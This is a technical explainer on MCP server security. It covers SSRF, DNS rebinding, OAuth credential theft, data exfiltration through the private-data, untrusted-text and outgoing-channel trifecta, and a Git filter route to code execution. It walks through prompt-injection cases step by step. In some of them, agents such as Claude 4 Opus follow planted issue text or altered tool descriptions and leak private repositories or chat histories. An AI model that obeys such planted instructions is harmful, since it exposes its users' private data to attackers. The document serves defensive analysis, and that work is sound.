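When a local server opens a file, the operating system checks whether the developer's account may read it. The operating system normally makes no such check on outgoing connections, so any program the developer starts can connect to any address the laptop can reach.

Unconstrained network access has three parts. The first is outward reach, the ability to contact the public internet, which the fetch server needs and which an attacker can use to send private data out. The second is inward reach, the ability to contact places the attacker cannot, such as an internal site behind a company VPN. The third is that a server using HTTP accepts connections from other programs on the laptop, and sometimes from other machines.

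### How a fetch tool reaches internal addresses

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a program fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. It is an old problem on the web, where an attacker can get a site that previews links to fetch a page from its owner's internal network. With an MCP server, the model supplies the address, and hostile text can steer the model.

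Suppose a company runs the coding assistant and its servers on a rented cloud machine. An attack on the documentation task could then go like this:

1. The agent calls `web-fetch` to read a library's manual. Hidden text on the page tells AI assistants that the manual continues at `169.254.169.254`.
2. The model calls `web-fetch` again with that address. The schema asks for a string, so the request is valid.
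3. The server connects. This address works only from inside a cloud machine and leads to the provider's metadata service, which gives programs on the machine information about it, including temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.
4. The metadata service doesn't ask for a password, because it assumes that any request from the machine is legitimate. It replies with the credentials.
5. The server returns the reply as the result of the tool call, and the host adds it to the model's context.

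The third-party server `auth-fetch-mcp` had this flaw. Its `auth_fetch` tool could return the credentials in its response, and its `download_media` tool could save them to disk, according to GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026). Whether the attack works depends partly on the cloud provider. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services answer only requests that carry a special header, and Amazon's newer version first requires a token that an ordinary page request can't obtain. Amazon's older version, where a company still allows it, answers any request.

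A laptop has no metadata service, but a tool server running on it can reach local databases and test sites, which developers often leave without a password because only the laptop itself can connect to them. The attacker may not need to see the reply. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance notes that error messages can reveal which internal services exist, and that some requests change data on the service that receives them.

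The security firm Bishop Fox considers MCP servers particularly exposed because retrieving content is one of their most common functions. One of its examples is `mcp-atlassian`, a server for Atlassian's products with over 4 million downloads, in which SSRF led to code execution.

The proper scope of a fetch tool is harder to define than that of `read-file`. A developer may well ask the assistant to read documentation from a test site on the laptop, so blocking every internal address also blocks some legitimate work. The best compromise is probably to block internal addresses by default and let the user name exceptions in the launch configuration, which hostile text can't change.

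### Why simple address checks fail

A server can refuse addresses in ranges reserved for internal use, such as `127.0.0.0/8` for the machine itself, `192.168.0.0/16` for private networks and `169.254.0.0/16`, which includes the metadata service. But a URL usually contains a name, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into a numeric address chosen by the domain's owner.

The server `mcp-searxng` checked the name in a URL against a list of forbidden names and addresses without looking up the IP address the name pointed to, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026). An attacker could pass the check by registering a domain and pointing it at `127.0.0.1`. A list of forbidden names can also be incomplete. Until version 0.4.106, a server for CKAN, a system for publishing open data, blocked `localhost` but not `ip6-localhost` and `ip6-loopback`, which refer to the same machine, according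 to OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026).

Numeric addresses can also get past security checks, because the same address can be written in several ways. `auth-fetch-mcp` added a check for private addresses after its first SSRF flaw, but GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* describes how an alternative notation bypassed it. IPv6, the newer address system, can represent the older IPv4 address `127.0.0.1` as `::ffff:127.0.0.1`, which Node.js rewrites in hexadecimal as `::ffff:7f00:1`. The server checked whether the last part, `7f00:1`, was an IPv4 address, found that it wasn't, and let the request through. Other notations use octal or hexadecimal numbers, and Model Context Protocol advises programmers not to write their own address parsers.

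A redirect bypasses a check that examines only the first address. The model supplies the URL of a public page, the tool server approves it, and the page redirects to an internal address. Most HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically.

Finally, the DNS answer can change between the check and the connection. This is called DNS rebinding, and it resembles the race between checking a file's path and opening the file. IBM's ContextForge gateway, which forwards agents' requests to tools, left an unusually long gap because it stored a tool's URL when a user registered the tool and did not check it again on later calls. IBM warned that in versions up to 1.0.6, a user with few privileges could register a harmless domain and later point it at the internal network. A second IBM bulletin covers another DNS rebinding flaw, in versions up to 1.0.8, that returned the whole internal reply to the caller.

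A sound check therefore examines the numeric address to which the server is about to connect, and repeats the examination for every redirect. In simplified form:

```python
def safe_fetch(url):
    for _ in range(5):
        addresses = resolve(host_of(url))
        if not all(is_public(a) for a in addresses):
            raise Refused(url)
        reply = request(url, connect_to=addresses[0])
        if not reply.is_redirect:
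            return reply
        url = reply.redirect_target
    raise Refused("too many redirects")
```

`resolve` looks up the numeric addresses in DNS, and `is_public` should come from a maintained library that handles every address notation. The important argument is `connect_to`, which makes the server connect to the address it just checked. An ordinary request would look up the name again and might get a different address.

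Even programmers who try to block requests to private addresses make mistakes. The third-party `mcp-fetch-server` had a function to detect private addresses, but it did not work, apparently because the code passed it the whole URL. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) recommends version 1.1.0, which fixed this. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a new SSRF flaw, introduced in version 1.1.0, in the functions that check the URL and the resolved address. Version 1.2.0 fixes it. The new flaw's severity score of 9.2 out of 10 assumes that an attacker can send requests to the server directly. On a laptop where the server uses stdio, the attacker would first have to steer the agent. OffSeq has no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

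### The October 2026 findings

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organizations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers after he reported them. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, explains that the servers made the same mistake. They built requests from a URL, path or endpoint that the agent supplied, without checking where the address led.

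Google's case is the best documented because Google published its own description of the flaw. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases includes a general tool for sending HTTP requests to a service. The toolbox cleaned the caller's input, but its HTTP client followed all redirects and did not check the destination's IP address. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a crafted path could trigger a redirect on the service and send the toolbox to an internal address. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated it 8.0 out of 10 for severity. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding. Its advisory credits Mohiuddin.

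For the other four, the evidence is Mohiuddin's own account:

- JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One compared the domain with a list of approved ones, and the other fetched any URL. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's URL at all. The bank's disclosure team confirmed the flaw, which Mohiuddin rates as medium severity, and deployed a fix.
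- Weaviate restricted the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's own API hosts.
- DINUM's server for the French open-data platform fetched URLs that came from the suppliers of the data. An attacker would therefore not necessarily have needed to influence the agent's prompt, only the data.
- Tangerang's government fixed a flaw of the same type.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but he was looking for this flaw, and five cases don't show how many servers he examined without finding it. The JPMorgan case is perhaps the most instructive, since the original project avoided the problem by not accepting arbitrary addresses, and the flaw appeared when someone added a more flexible tool. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin also has unresolved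 findings in five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims.

Mohiuddin had already proposed rules for preventing such flaws in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), lists him under the surname Syed. It would require servers to check the IP address when they connect, and it recommends that they not follow redirects by default. It also cites public reports of SSRF. Issues 4116, 4143 and 4205 in the MCP project's repository of reference servers concern a server that fetches web pages, and issue 1626 in Microsoft's `playwright-mcp` repository concerns one that controls a browser. The risk is greater with a browser because it may be logged in to the user's accounts.

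The technical advice is sound, but the draft has little authority. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and Syed submitted this one as an individual, without a working group. It expired on 3 December 2026. Its claim that the MCP specification contains no normative security requirements is also too strong, since the specification requires servers to validate tool inputs. The accompanying scanner, `mcp-safeguard`, had detected SSRF only in test servers built to contain it.

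### Connections that a server accepts

Unlike a stdio server, an HTTP server listens for connections at an address its author chooses. If it listens on `127.0.0.1` (localhost), only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens on `0.0.0.0`, it accepts connections through every network interface, so other people on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to reach it, or anyone on the internet if it runs on a cloud machine with no firewall. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* notes that an MCP server accepts requests from any client that can send them, whether or not an AI assistant is involved. An attacker who can connect to a server that requires no login therefore doesn't need prompt injection to use it.

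The internet company Akamai found such a server while reviewing about 300 official ones. It was StarTree's MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database for analyzing large streams of data. With HTTP enabled, the server listened on `0.0.0.0` without authenticating callers. It passed their queries to the database over its own connection, and its only safeguard was to check that a query began with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore read any table that the server could read, without a database account. Akamai warns of a "full remote takeover of the database", but it describes only read access. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

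StarTree added an optional login in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai contacted the company, but the weak check on queries remained. Akamai also found a server from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba that let any caller search an index of database structures. The index may contain table names and other sensitive details. Alibaba decided not to fix the problem.

### How a web page reaches a local server

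Listening only on localhost keeps other machines out, but the developer's browser runs on the same machine and executes scripts from every site the developer visits. Browsers normally prevent a script from reading replies from any other origin, meaning any other combination of protocol, name and port. DNS rebinding gets around this rule:

1. The developer visits a page on the attacker's domain, which the attacker serves on the same port number that the local MCP server uses.
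2. The attacker changes the domain's DNS record to `127.0.0.1`.
3. A script on the page sends a second request to the same domain. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the local MCP server.
4. The name and the port haven't changed, so the browser treats the reply as coming from the attacker's own site and lets the script read it. The script can now list the server's tools and call them.

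The server can detect this by checking the request's `Host` header, where the browser puts the name from the URL. A genuine local request contains `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`, while the attacker's contains the attacker's domain. Requiring a login also works, since the script doesn't have the password or token.

The official Python SDK includes a check for this, but it was off by default for a long time. According to *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* (2025), published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, version 1.23.0 switched it on automatically for servers on localhost, but programmers who use the lower-level components still have to configure it themselves. The check also did not cover an older WebSocket transport in the SDK, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*. Google's MCP Toolbox had a similar gap. Google added settings for allowed hosts and origins, but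 GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) reports that an older part of the code still sent a header that permitted every origin.

A server on localhost is most dangerous when it can start other programs. MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, has a web page that tells a background program, the proxy, which command to run to launch the server under test. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy accepted commands without a login from anyone who could connect to it, so an attacker could run any command with the developer's permissions. This vulnerability, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4.

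The security company Oligo, which reported the flaw, showed that a malicious web page could exploit it if a developer visited the page while Inspector was running, even if the developer had never installed an untrusted server. Browsers let a page send many kinds of request to other sites even when they hide the replies, and the page did not need the proxy's reply because the harm was done once the proxy started the command. Oligo's demonstration used the address `0.0.0.0`, which some browsers treated as the local machine without applying their usual protection for local addresses. Inspector 0.14.1 requires a secret token for each session and checks which site a request comes from.

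### Addresses that a server gives to the client

A malicious server can also carry out SSRF through the client. When a remote server requires a login, the client uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The client asks the server which login service to use, then fetches further details from the addresses it receives, which a malicious server can set to internal ones. The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires clients that run on servers to consider this risk but only recommends blocking private addresses. The Spring AI project's MCP security library did not check these addresses when it registered itself automatically with new login services, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package*.

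A server can exploit schemas as well as login. The Python SDK's client used to check each tool result against a schema supplied by the server, and a schema can refer to another document by its address. The client opened any address the server put there, which GitLab notes could be an internal web page or a file on the client's own disk.

The more serious flaw in the Python SDK, which its maintainers disclosed in September 2026, let a malicious server steal login credentials. To get an access token, an OAuth client sends up to three credentials to an address called the token endpoint. The client secret is the application's own password. The authorization code is a one-time code that the login service issues after the user approves the login. The PKCE proof key is a one-time value that proves the program presenting the code also started the login, so a thief with only the code can't use it.

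Affected versions did not always check whether the token endpoint belonged to the real login service. A malicious server could name an attacker's login service, or it could name the real service but give the attacker's address as the token endpoint. In the second case, the user saw the genuine login page and approved the request, and the client then sent all three values to the attacker. PKCE offered no protection because the client sent the proof key along with the code. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the security firm Cycode, which reported the flaw, showed that the attacker could exchange these values for a working access token with all the application's permissions.

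The maintainers' advisory rates the flaw 6.5 when a person has to start the login and 7.5 for the two kinds of client that log in unattended. It affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. Clients that use stdio are not affected, since they don't log in this way. In the fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, the client determines the expected login service before fetching any details and rejects any other.

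For the unattended clients, however, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the login service. Without it, the client relies on the MCP server to identify the correct service. Draft text for the Model Context Protocol specification likewise warns that comparing the login service with an expected value gives no protection if that value came from an unvalidated source. The issuer setting is easy to overlook because version 1.30.0 gives only a type of warning that Python hides by default. The Hacker News also recommends replacing the client secret if the client may already have connected to an untrusted server, because a stolen secret works until it is changed.

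## How private data gets out

Repairing faulty checks on paths and addresses does not prevent all exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place where an unauthorized party can read it. Even when every server works as its author intended, an agent can move private data off a laptop on an outsider's behalf by passing what one tool returns to another.

### The three-part condition

An attacker who can only plant text for an agent to read needs the agent's tools to supply three things:

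- P, access to private data, such as files, email or private source code.
- U, exposure to untrusted text, meaning anything an outsider can write and the model will read.
- E, an outgoing channel, meaning any way of sending data to where the outsider can see it.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named this combination and warned that MCP encourages people to assemble it by mixing tools from different sources. For a set S of connected tools, let P(S) be true if at least one tool in S gives access to private data, and define U(S) and E(S) in the same way. Planted text can cause a leak only if

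P(S) ∧ U(S) ∧ E(S)

is true. One server can supply all three elements, or three servers can supply one each. Tools built into the host count too, and a built-in shell can supply all three.

The ability to send data out is the easiest part of an attack to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can pass on stolen data, because the data can be included in the URL. Loading an image or getting the user to click a link is enough.

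Even with a complete set, a leak happens only if the model follows the planted text, and some models do so far less often than others. If any part of the set is missing, this kind of leak is blocked even if the model always follows planted text.

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, describes the same problem as a toxic flow, a sequence of tool calls that ends in a security violation. For example, an agent might read a web page, then open a private file, then send a message. Its scanner, MCP-scan, draws a graph of the possible sequences. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, and then scores the dangerous sequences. Because an agent may combine its tools in any way, the analysis has to consider every subset of them. In their post on annotations, the MCP maintainers similarly call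 the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server".

### Four servers and their combinations

Suppose the developer adds two servers to the filesystem and fetch servers of the documentation task, so that four are available:

- The filesystem server has P. It reads the developer's own files, and in this example no outsider can write to them.
- The weather server has E. The model sends it the name of a place, and it returns only numbers. Numbers can't carry instructions, but the place name is free text that leaves the machine.
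- The fetch server has U and E. Web pages contain strangers' text, and the address of a page can carry private data to the site's owner.
- The calendar server has P and U. It can only read appointments, but some of them are invitations written by outsiders.

None of the four has all three elements. The pairs look like this:

| Pair | Elements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem and weather | P, E | U |
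| Filesystem and calendar | P, U | E |
| Weather and fetch | U, E | P |
| Filesystem and fetch | P, U, E | nothing |
| Weather and calendar | P, U, E | nothing |
| Fetch and calendar | P, U, E | nothing |

Three of the six possible pairs of servers have everything this attack needs. So do all four sets of three, because each contains one of those pairs. A developer with only the filesystem and calendar servers is safe from this attack until they add the weather server, which looks like the most harmless of the four.

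An attack using the weather and calendar servers would start with an invitation whose description contains hidden instructions. The agent reads it along with the private appointments, then asks for the weather in a "place" whose name is the text of another appointment. This works only if the attacker can see the requests that the weather service receives, so a legitimate weather service is a much worse channel than a web page the attacker controls. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) covers the case where the weather server itself is malicious. That server could not query the user's banking server, but it could get the assistant to do so and then obtain the data.

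The labels also depend on how people use the tools. If the developer downloads a stranger's project into the folder, the filesystem server gains the label U, and combining it with the weather server is then enough for private data to get out.

### The GitHub case

GitHub's official MCP server can supply all three elements by itself. In a demonstration on 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used a test account with one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The attack went as follows:

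1. The attacker opened an issue, GitHub's form for bug reports and suggestions, in the public repository. Anyone may do this. The issue complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a section about the author, based on the author's other repositories.
2. The user asked Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the issue through the GitHub server and followed its instructions.
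4. It read the private repositories, using the access the user had granted.
5. It added what it had found to a pull request, a proposed change, in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request contained the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

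Each call was a legitimate use of the server, so the server's code had no bug to fix. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server alone. The NSA puts more emphasis on the user's grant of blanket access to the tools, which may cover reading and writing in every repository, public or private. Both explanations are right, and narrower access would have prevented this leak even if the model had followed the instructions in the issue.

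Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. This rule stops the attack between steps 3 and 4, but it also prevents any task that spans two repositories. It doesn't protect private data from other servers, so an agent that also had the filesystem server could still copy a local file into a public pull request. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule, but users can get much of the same protection by giving the server a token that works for only one repository.

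Similar attacks work through other trackers. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes one that Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published in August 2025. An attacker could take control of the Cursor coding agent by planting text in Jira, a work-tracking tool.

### The WhatsApp case

In the GitHub case, the planted text arrived as data. It can also arrive in a tool's description, which the host places in the model's context before the user asks for anything. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that an attacker controlled. The attacker's server offered one tool, which returned a fact of the day.

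1. The user installed the second server and approved its tool, which at that point had an innocent description.
2. When the server started for the second time, it supplied a different description. The new one contained instructions about the trusted server's `send_message` tool: replace the recipient with a number belonging to the attacker, and include the chat history in the message.
3. The user asked the agent to send an ordinary WhatsApp message.
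4. The model followed the altered description and called the trusted server, which sent the history to the attacker.

The agent did not need to call the fact-of-the-day tool. The protocol's isolation between servers was not broken, because the hostile server saw none of the messages. Invariant Labs observes that running that server in a sandbox would have made no difference, because it only had to supply a few sentences to the model.

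Two weaknesses in the hosts helped the attack. Some clients showed a tool's description when the user first approved the tool, but did not report later changes. Cursor and Claude Desktop asked before sending the message, but Cursor's dialog showed a short greeting and put the stolen history far to the right, where a user would see it only by scrolling sideways. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which few people would recognize as wrong.

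Two days later the researchers added a version that needed no hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent read it when it listed the user's chats. This leaked the user's contacts, since the WhatsApp server has P, U and E by itself. The attack was harder to achieve, and the researchers had to shape the message to look like the end of the tool's own output. They suggest that models may treat tool output as less authoritative than tool descriptions. If so, a hostile description is more dangerous than hostile output, and anyone checking a set of tools for U should count every description from an author they don't trust.

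### Parasitic toolchains

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible with the tools the researchers picked. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked how many public servers could be used in one. They call the pattern a parasitic toolchain attack because planted text uses legitimate tools the user has already connected. The agent first takes in the planted text (U), then collects private data (P) and finally discloses it (E).

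The researchers gathered 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public directories. A language model read the tool descriptions, three reviewers checked its judgments, and 5,666 tools looked potentially risky. The researchers then ran those tools in Cursor with planted test data and confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools gathered, had at least one of the three capabilities. These tools belonged to 370 servers, or 27.2% of all the servers.

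Nearly all of those servers had only one capability, and just two had all three. Someone vetting the servers one by one would therefore find almost nothing alarming, but a user needs only a few of them to get all three capabilities.

The counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts the researchers could not easily obtain, and others needed databases or desktop programs that were impractical to set up at scale. The researchers also defined outgoing channels narrowly, as tools that send or publish text. The study lists 18 ingestion tools but no outgoing ones for Bright Data, a web-scraping server. By Willison's standard, a tool that fetches any address it is given is also an outgoing channel.

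To test whether the parts of such an attack work together, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, each combining three popular tools. They put instructions on a web page or in an email and had a simulated user ask Cursor to read it, with automatic approval switched on. They tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts leaked data. The most successful chain, which used the fetch and filesystem servers from the documentation task and a Gmail server, leaked data in eight of its ten attempts. The only chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers think the model was reluctant to use such unrelated tools together, though ten chains are too few to establish that.

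With the fetch, filesystem and Gmail chain, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of host. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt in five hosts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in more than 70% of attempts. The researchers used three fixed styles of instruction, whereas a determined attacker would tune the instructions against the models that refused.

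### Pynt's estimate for ten servers

Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, a study for Pynt, a company that sells API security products, scored popular MCP setups on whether they exposed a sensitive capability, such as running code or accessing files, and whether they processed input from an untrusted source. According to Pynt, 72% exposed a sensitive capability, 13% processed untrusted input, and 9% were high-risk because they did both. Pynt's widely repeated estimate of the risk rises from 9% with one server to 92% with ten.

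*MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula. The obvious guess is that each server independently has a 9% chance of being high-risk. The chance that at least one of ten is high-risk would then be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. But that ignores pairs in which one server reads untrusted text and a different one has the sensitive capability, which are the whole point of the exercise. The chance that *n* randomly chosen servers have both traits between them is

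1 − aⁿ − bⁿ + cⁿ

where *a* is the share of servers without a sensitive capability, *b* the share that take no untrusted input, and *c* the share with neither trait. Adding cⁿ corrects for subtracting the sets with neither trait twice.

With *a* = 0.19, *b* = 0.78 and *c* = 0.06, this formula reproduces all five of the published figures. Those values are correct if 72% of servers have only the sensitive trait, 13% have only the untrusted one, and a further 9% have both. Yet Pynt presents 72% and 13% as totals, which would already include the 9%. In that case *a* = 0.28, *b* = 0.87 and *c* = 0.24, and the results are lower:

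| Servers | Published by Pynt | At least one server with both traits | Both traits in the set, if 72% and 13% are totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

So either Pynt's summary describes its shares inaccurately, or its calculation counts the high-risk servers twice. Yosef very likely used this method or an equivalent one, given the exact match at five points, but this can't be confirmed without the formula and the data.

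The larger problem is that the 92% figure is the chance that ten servers drawn at random include both traits, but VentureBeat reported it as a "92% probability of exploitation" and Pynt itself writes of "exploitation risk". The calculation leaves out whether anyone attacks and whether the model refuses, and real users choose servers that suit their work. The traits also differ from the three-part condition. A sensitive capability can mean reading private files, running code or calling an outside service, so a set of servers can count as high-risk with no way to send data out. The calculation does show that, on either reading of the shares, the chance of having both traits more than doubles when a user goes from one server to two.

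### What removing one element costs

The three incomplete pairs among the four servers each lack a different element, and they show what is left after removing it.

Without P, the developer keeps the weather and fetch servers. A malicious page can still mislead the agent, but the agent has no secrets to leak. This setup suits research on public material but doesn't work for the documentation task, which needs the source code. A compromise is to group tools by the sensitivity of their data, as the NSA recommends, so that public tools handle public data and an organization controls and separates access to the rest. The agent that reads the web then runs in a different session from the agent that reads the files, and the user has to carry results from one to the other. The separation depends on the user's care, because a summary copied from the first session can carry planted text into the second.

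Without U, the developer keeps the filesystem and weather servers, and an outsider can't steer the agent. Users most often want to keep this element, because much of the reason for having an agent is to read what other people have written. In December, GitHub (2025) announced an optional lockdown mode for its server, which hides text in public repositories if its writer lacks permission to change the code. This mode would have blocked the Pacman attack at step 3, but it also makes the server return an error when the agent opens an outsider's issue, so a maintainer can't use the agent to go through bug reports from the public. GitHub also removes invisible characters and hidden text by default, but the Pacman issue was written in plain, visible English.

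A filter on U works only if it correctly recognizes insiders. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode that arose when one HTTP server handled several users. The server stored the first user's identity and permissions and applied them to later users, so it could show those users text it should have hidden.

Without an outgoing channel (E), the developer keeps the filesystem and calendar servers. Planted text can still make the agent write nonsense or damage files, but the data doesn't leave, apart from the copies that go to the model provider. Willison reports that vendors almost always fix such attacks by closing the outgoing channel. That channel is the easiest element to give up when the agent's job is to analyze something for its user, and the hardest when the job is to send, publish or fetch. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that would have stopped the pull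 request, and about 17% of users enable it, according to Model Context Protocol.

Vendors can also block some leaks by inspecting the data sent in tool calls. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls to public repositories and blocking calls in which it detects a secret, unless the user chooses to proceed. The scan would probably catch an API key, but it would have let the Pacman pull request through, because a salary or a plan to emigrate has no recognizable format.

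A host could also remove an element for only part of a session. Once the agent has read outside text, the host would treat the session as tainted and require approval for anything that sends data out. New annotations under discussion for the Model Context Protocol would support this, but they would have the same trust problem as the existing ones.

### Whether trusted destinations close the channel

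An agent that can reach only trusted services can still leak private data. In the GitHub case, the agent contacted only GitHub, which the user trusted and the task required, but the data became public because it went into a public repository that anyone can read. The WhatsApp attack likewise used WhatsApp's own service, but sent the data to the wrong recipient.

Private data can leak even if an agent can post only in a private Slack channel that the user's colleagues read. *Security Advisory*, from Embrace The Red, a blog about attacks on AI systems, describes this risk in a Slack server that Anthropic published and no longer maintains. Slack automatically visits links in messages to create previews. If the agent posts a link to the attacker's website with private data in the address, Slack sends that data to the attacker, even if no colleague clicks the link.

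A list of permitted domains stops the simplest attack, in which a fetch tool sends data straight to the attacker's site. The list limits which services can receive data, but not who can read it there. Controlling who can read it also requires restricting the repository, recipient or channel, and checking whether the service passes the data on.

### Leaks that need no misled model

All of these attacks work by misleading the model. A server's own code can leak data without doing so, and then U is unnecessary.

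The best-known case is `postmark-mcp`, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Postmark, an email delivery service, publishes a real MCP server of the same name on GitHub. A developer unconnected with the company copied that code to npm. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, counted fifteen versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy (BCC) of every email to an address the developer controlled. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, confirms the version and the method.

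The user asked for an email, the model chose the right tool and filled in the right recipient, and the approval prompt showed those arguments accurately. The server added the extra recipient afterwards. Even a perfectly obedient and cautious model would have done the same, and reading the prompt carefully would not have revealed the problem. Limiting the server to the email service the user had chosen would not have helped either, because the message left through that service.

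Koi guessed that about 300 organizations were using the package and that it was leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth led to active use. Paubox, an email security company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, so Koi's figure for organizations is probably much too high. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but existing installations would continue to send blind copies of emails until their owners uninstalled them.

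The developer took only email, but the package's ambient permissions would have let the same update read SSH keys too. A hostile author calls for different precautions, such as checking who published a package, reviewing updates before installing them and confining the process.

A non-malicious server can also leak data, even if nothing has misled the model, when it accepts unauthenticated requests from other programs. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes a WhatsApp MCP server whose message-sending component accepted connections on the user's machine without a login. Before version 0.2.1, any program on the machine could use it to send a WhatsApp message with a file attached, including files that the program had no permission to read itself.

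## How a tool call gains more authority

The operating system allowed the Git server to copy an SSH key into its storage because the developer's account may read that key. Privilege escalation means that a party gains the ability to do something it was not authorized to do. The server process and the developer could already open the key, but the author of the planted text, who could previously only publish it, can now decide which of the developer's files the agent opens.

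Let Auth(*p*) be the actions that the laptop's owner has allowed party *p* to take, and Can(*p*) the actions that *p* can bring about, either directly or by getting someone else's program to act. Party *p* has escalated its privileges when

Can(*p*) ⊈ Auth(*p*)

If *p* is the author of a web page, Auth(*p*) contains nothing on the laptop. The operating system can't apply this test because it checks only which account the requesting process runs under.

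In classic privilege escalation, a program moves from one account to a more powerful one, for example when a bug gives an ordinary user's program administrator rights. Beber's demonstration with `/etc/sudoers` accessed an administrator's file, but only because the server already ran as a privileged user. Most attacks on local servers stay inside one account and exploit a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

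Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* attributes the problem to tool requests that don't identify the user who made them. That matters for a server with many users, but on a personal laptop, identifying the user would not help because every request would correctly name the developer. The request would need to indicate whether the file path came from the developer or from a web page, and the model has already mixed input from the two.

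The right defense depends on the kind of escalation. Running a server without administrator rights limits classic privilege escalation but does not protect an SSH key that the server's own account can read. Attacks within one account also differ in severity. An attacker who exploits a path traversal flaw gets only the reach of one tool, perhaps the ability to read files, while one who can run commands gets all the account's permissions and bypasses tool schemas and approval prompts.

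### Writes that become execution

The usual way to get from a file tool to running commands is to write a file that another program will later run or read instructions from. A developer's laptop has many such files. The shell reads a startup file whenever a terminal opens, build tools run scripts from the project folder, and Git reads instructions from configuration files.

Cyata found a way to run code by combining the reference Git and Filesystem servers. The researchers first considered Git hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before a commit. But Git runs a hook only if the file is marked as executable, and neither the Filesystem server nor the editors built into coding assistants set that mark. The researchers then found filters, shell commands set in a repository's configuration that Git runs on a file's contents when someone stages the file or checks it out.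 Filters don't require an executable file because the command goes straight to the shell.

The attack went as follows:

1. Planted text led the agent to call `git_init` on a folder in which the Filesystem server could write.
2. The agent used the Filesystem server to add a filter to the new repository's configuration.
3. It wrote a file that applied the filter to certain other files, then a script for the filter to run, and a file to trigger it.
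4. It called `git_add` on the last file. Git ran the filter, and so the attacker's script, with the developer's permissions.

Neither server has a tool for running commands. Many people who had installed only the Git server were also exposed, because assistants such as Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot can write files themselves.

Removing `git_init` (CVE-2025-68143) broke this chain, but a project that is already a repository has its own configuration file. A file tool that can write anywhere in the project could probably add a filter to that file, and the next `git_add` would run it. It is therefore safer to exclude the `.git` folder from the tool's write access. Cyata notes that some of these ways of writing files have become more restricted since its tests.

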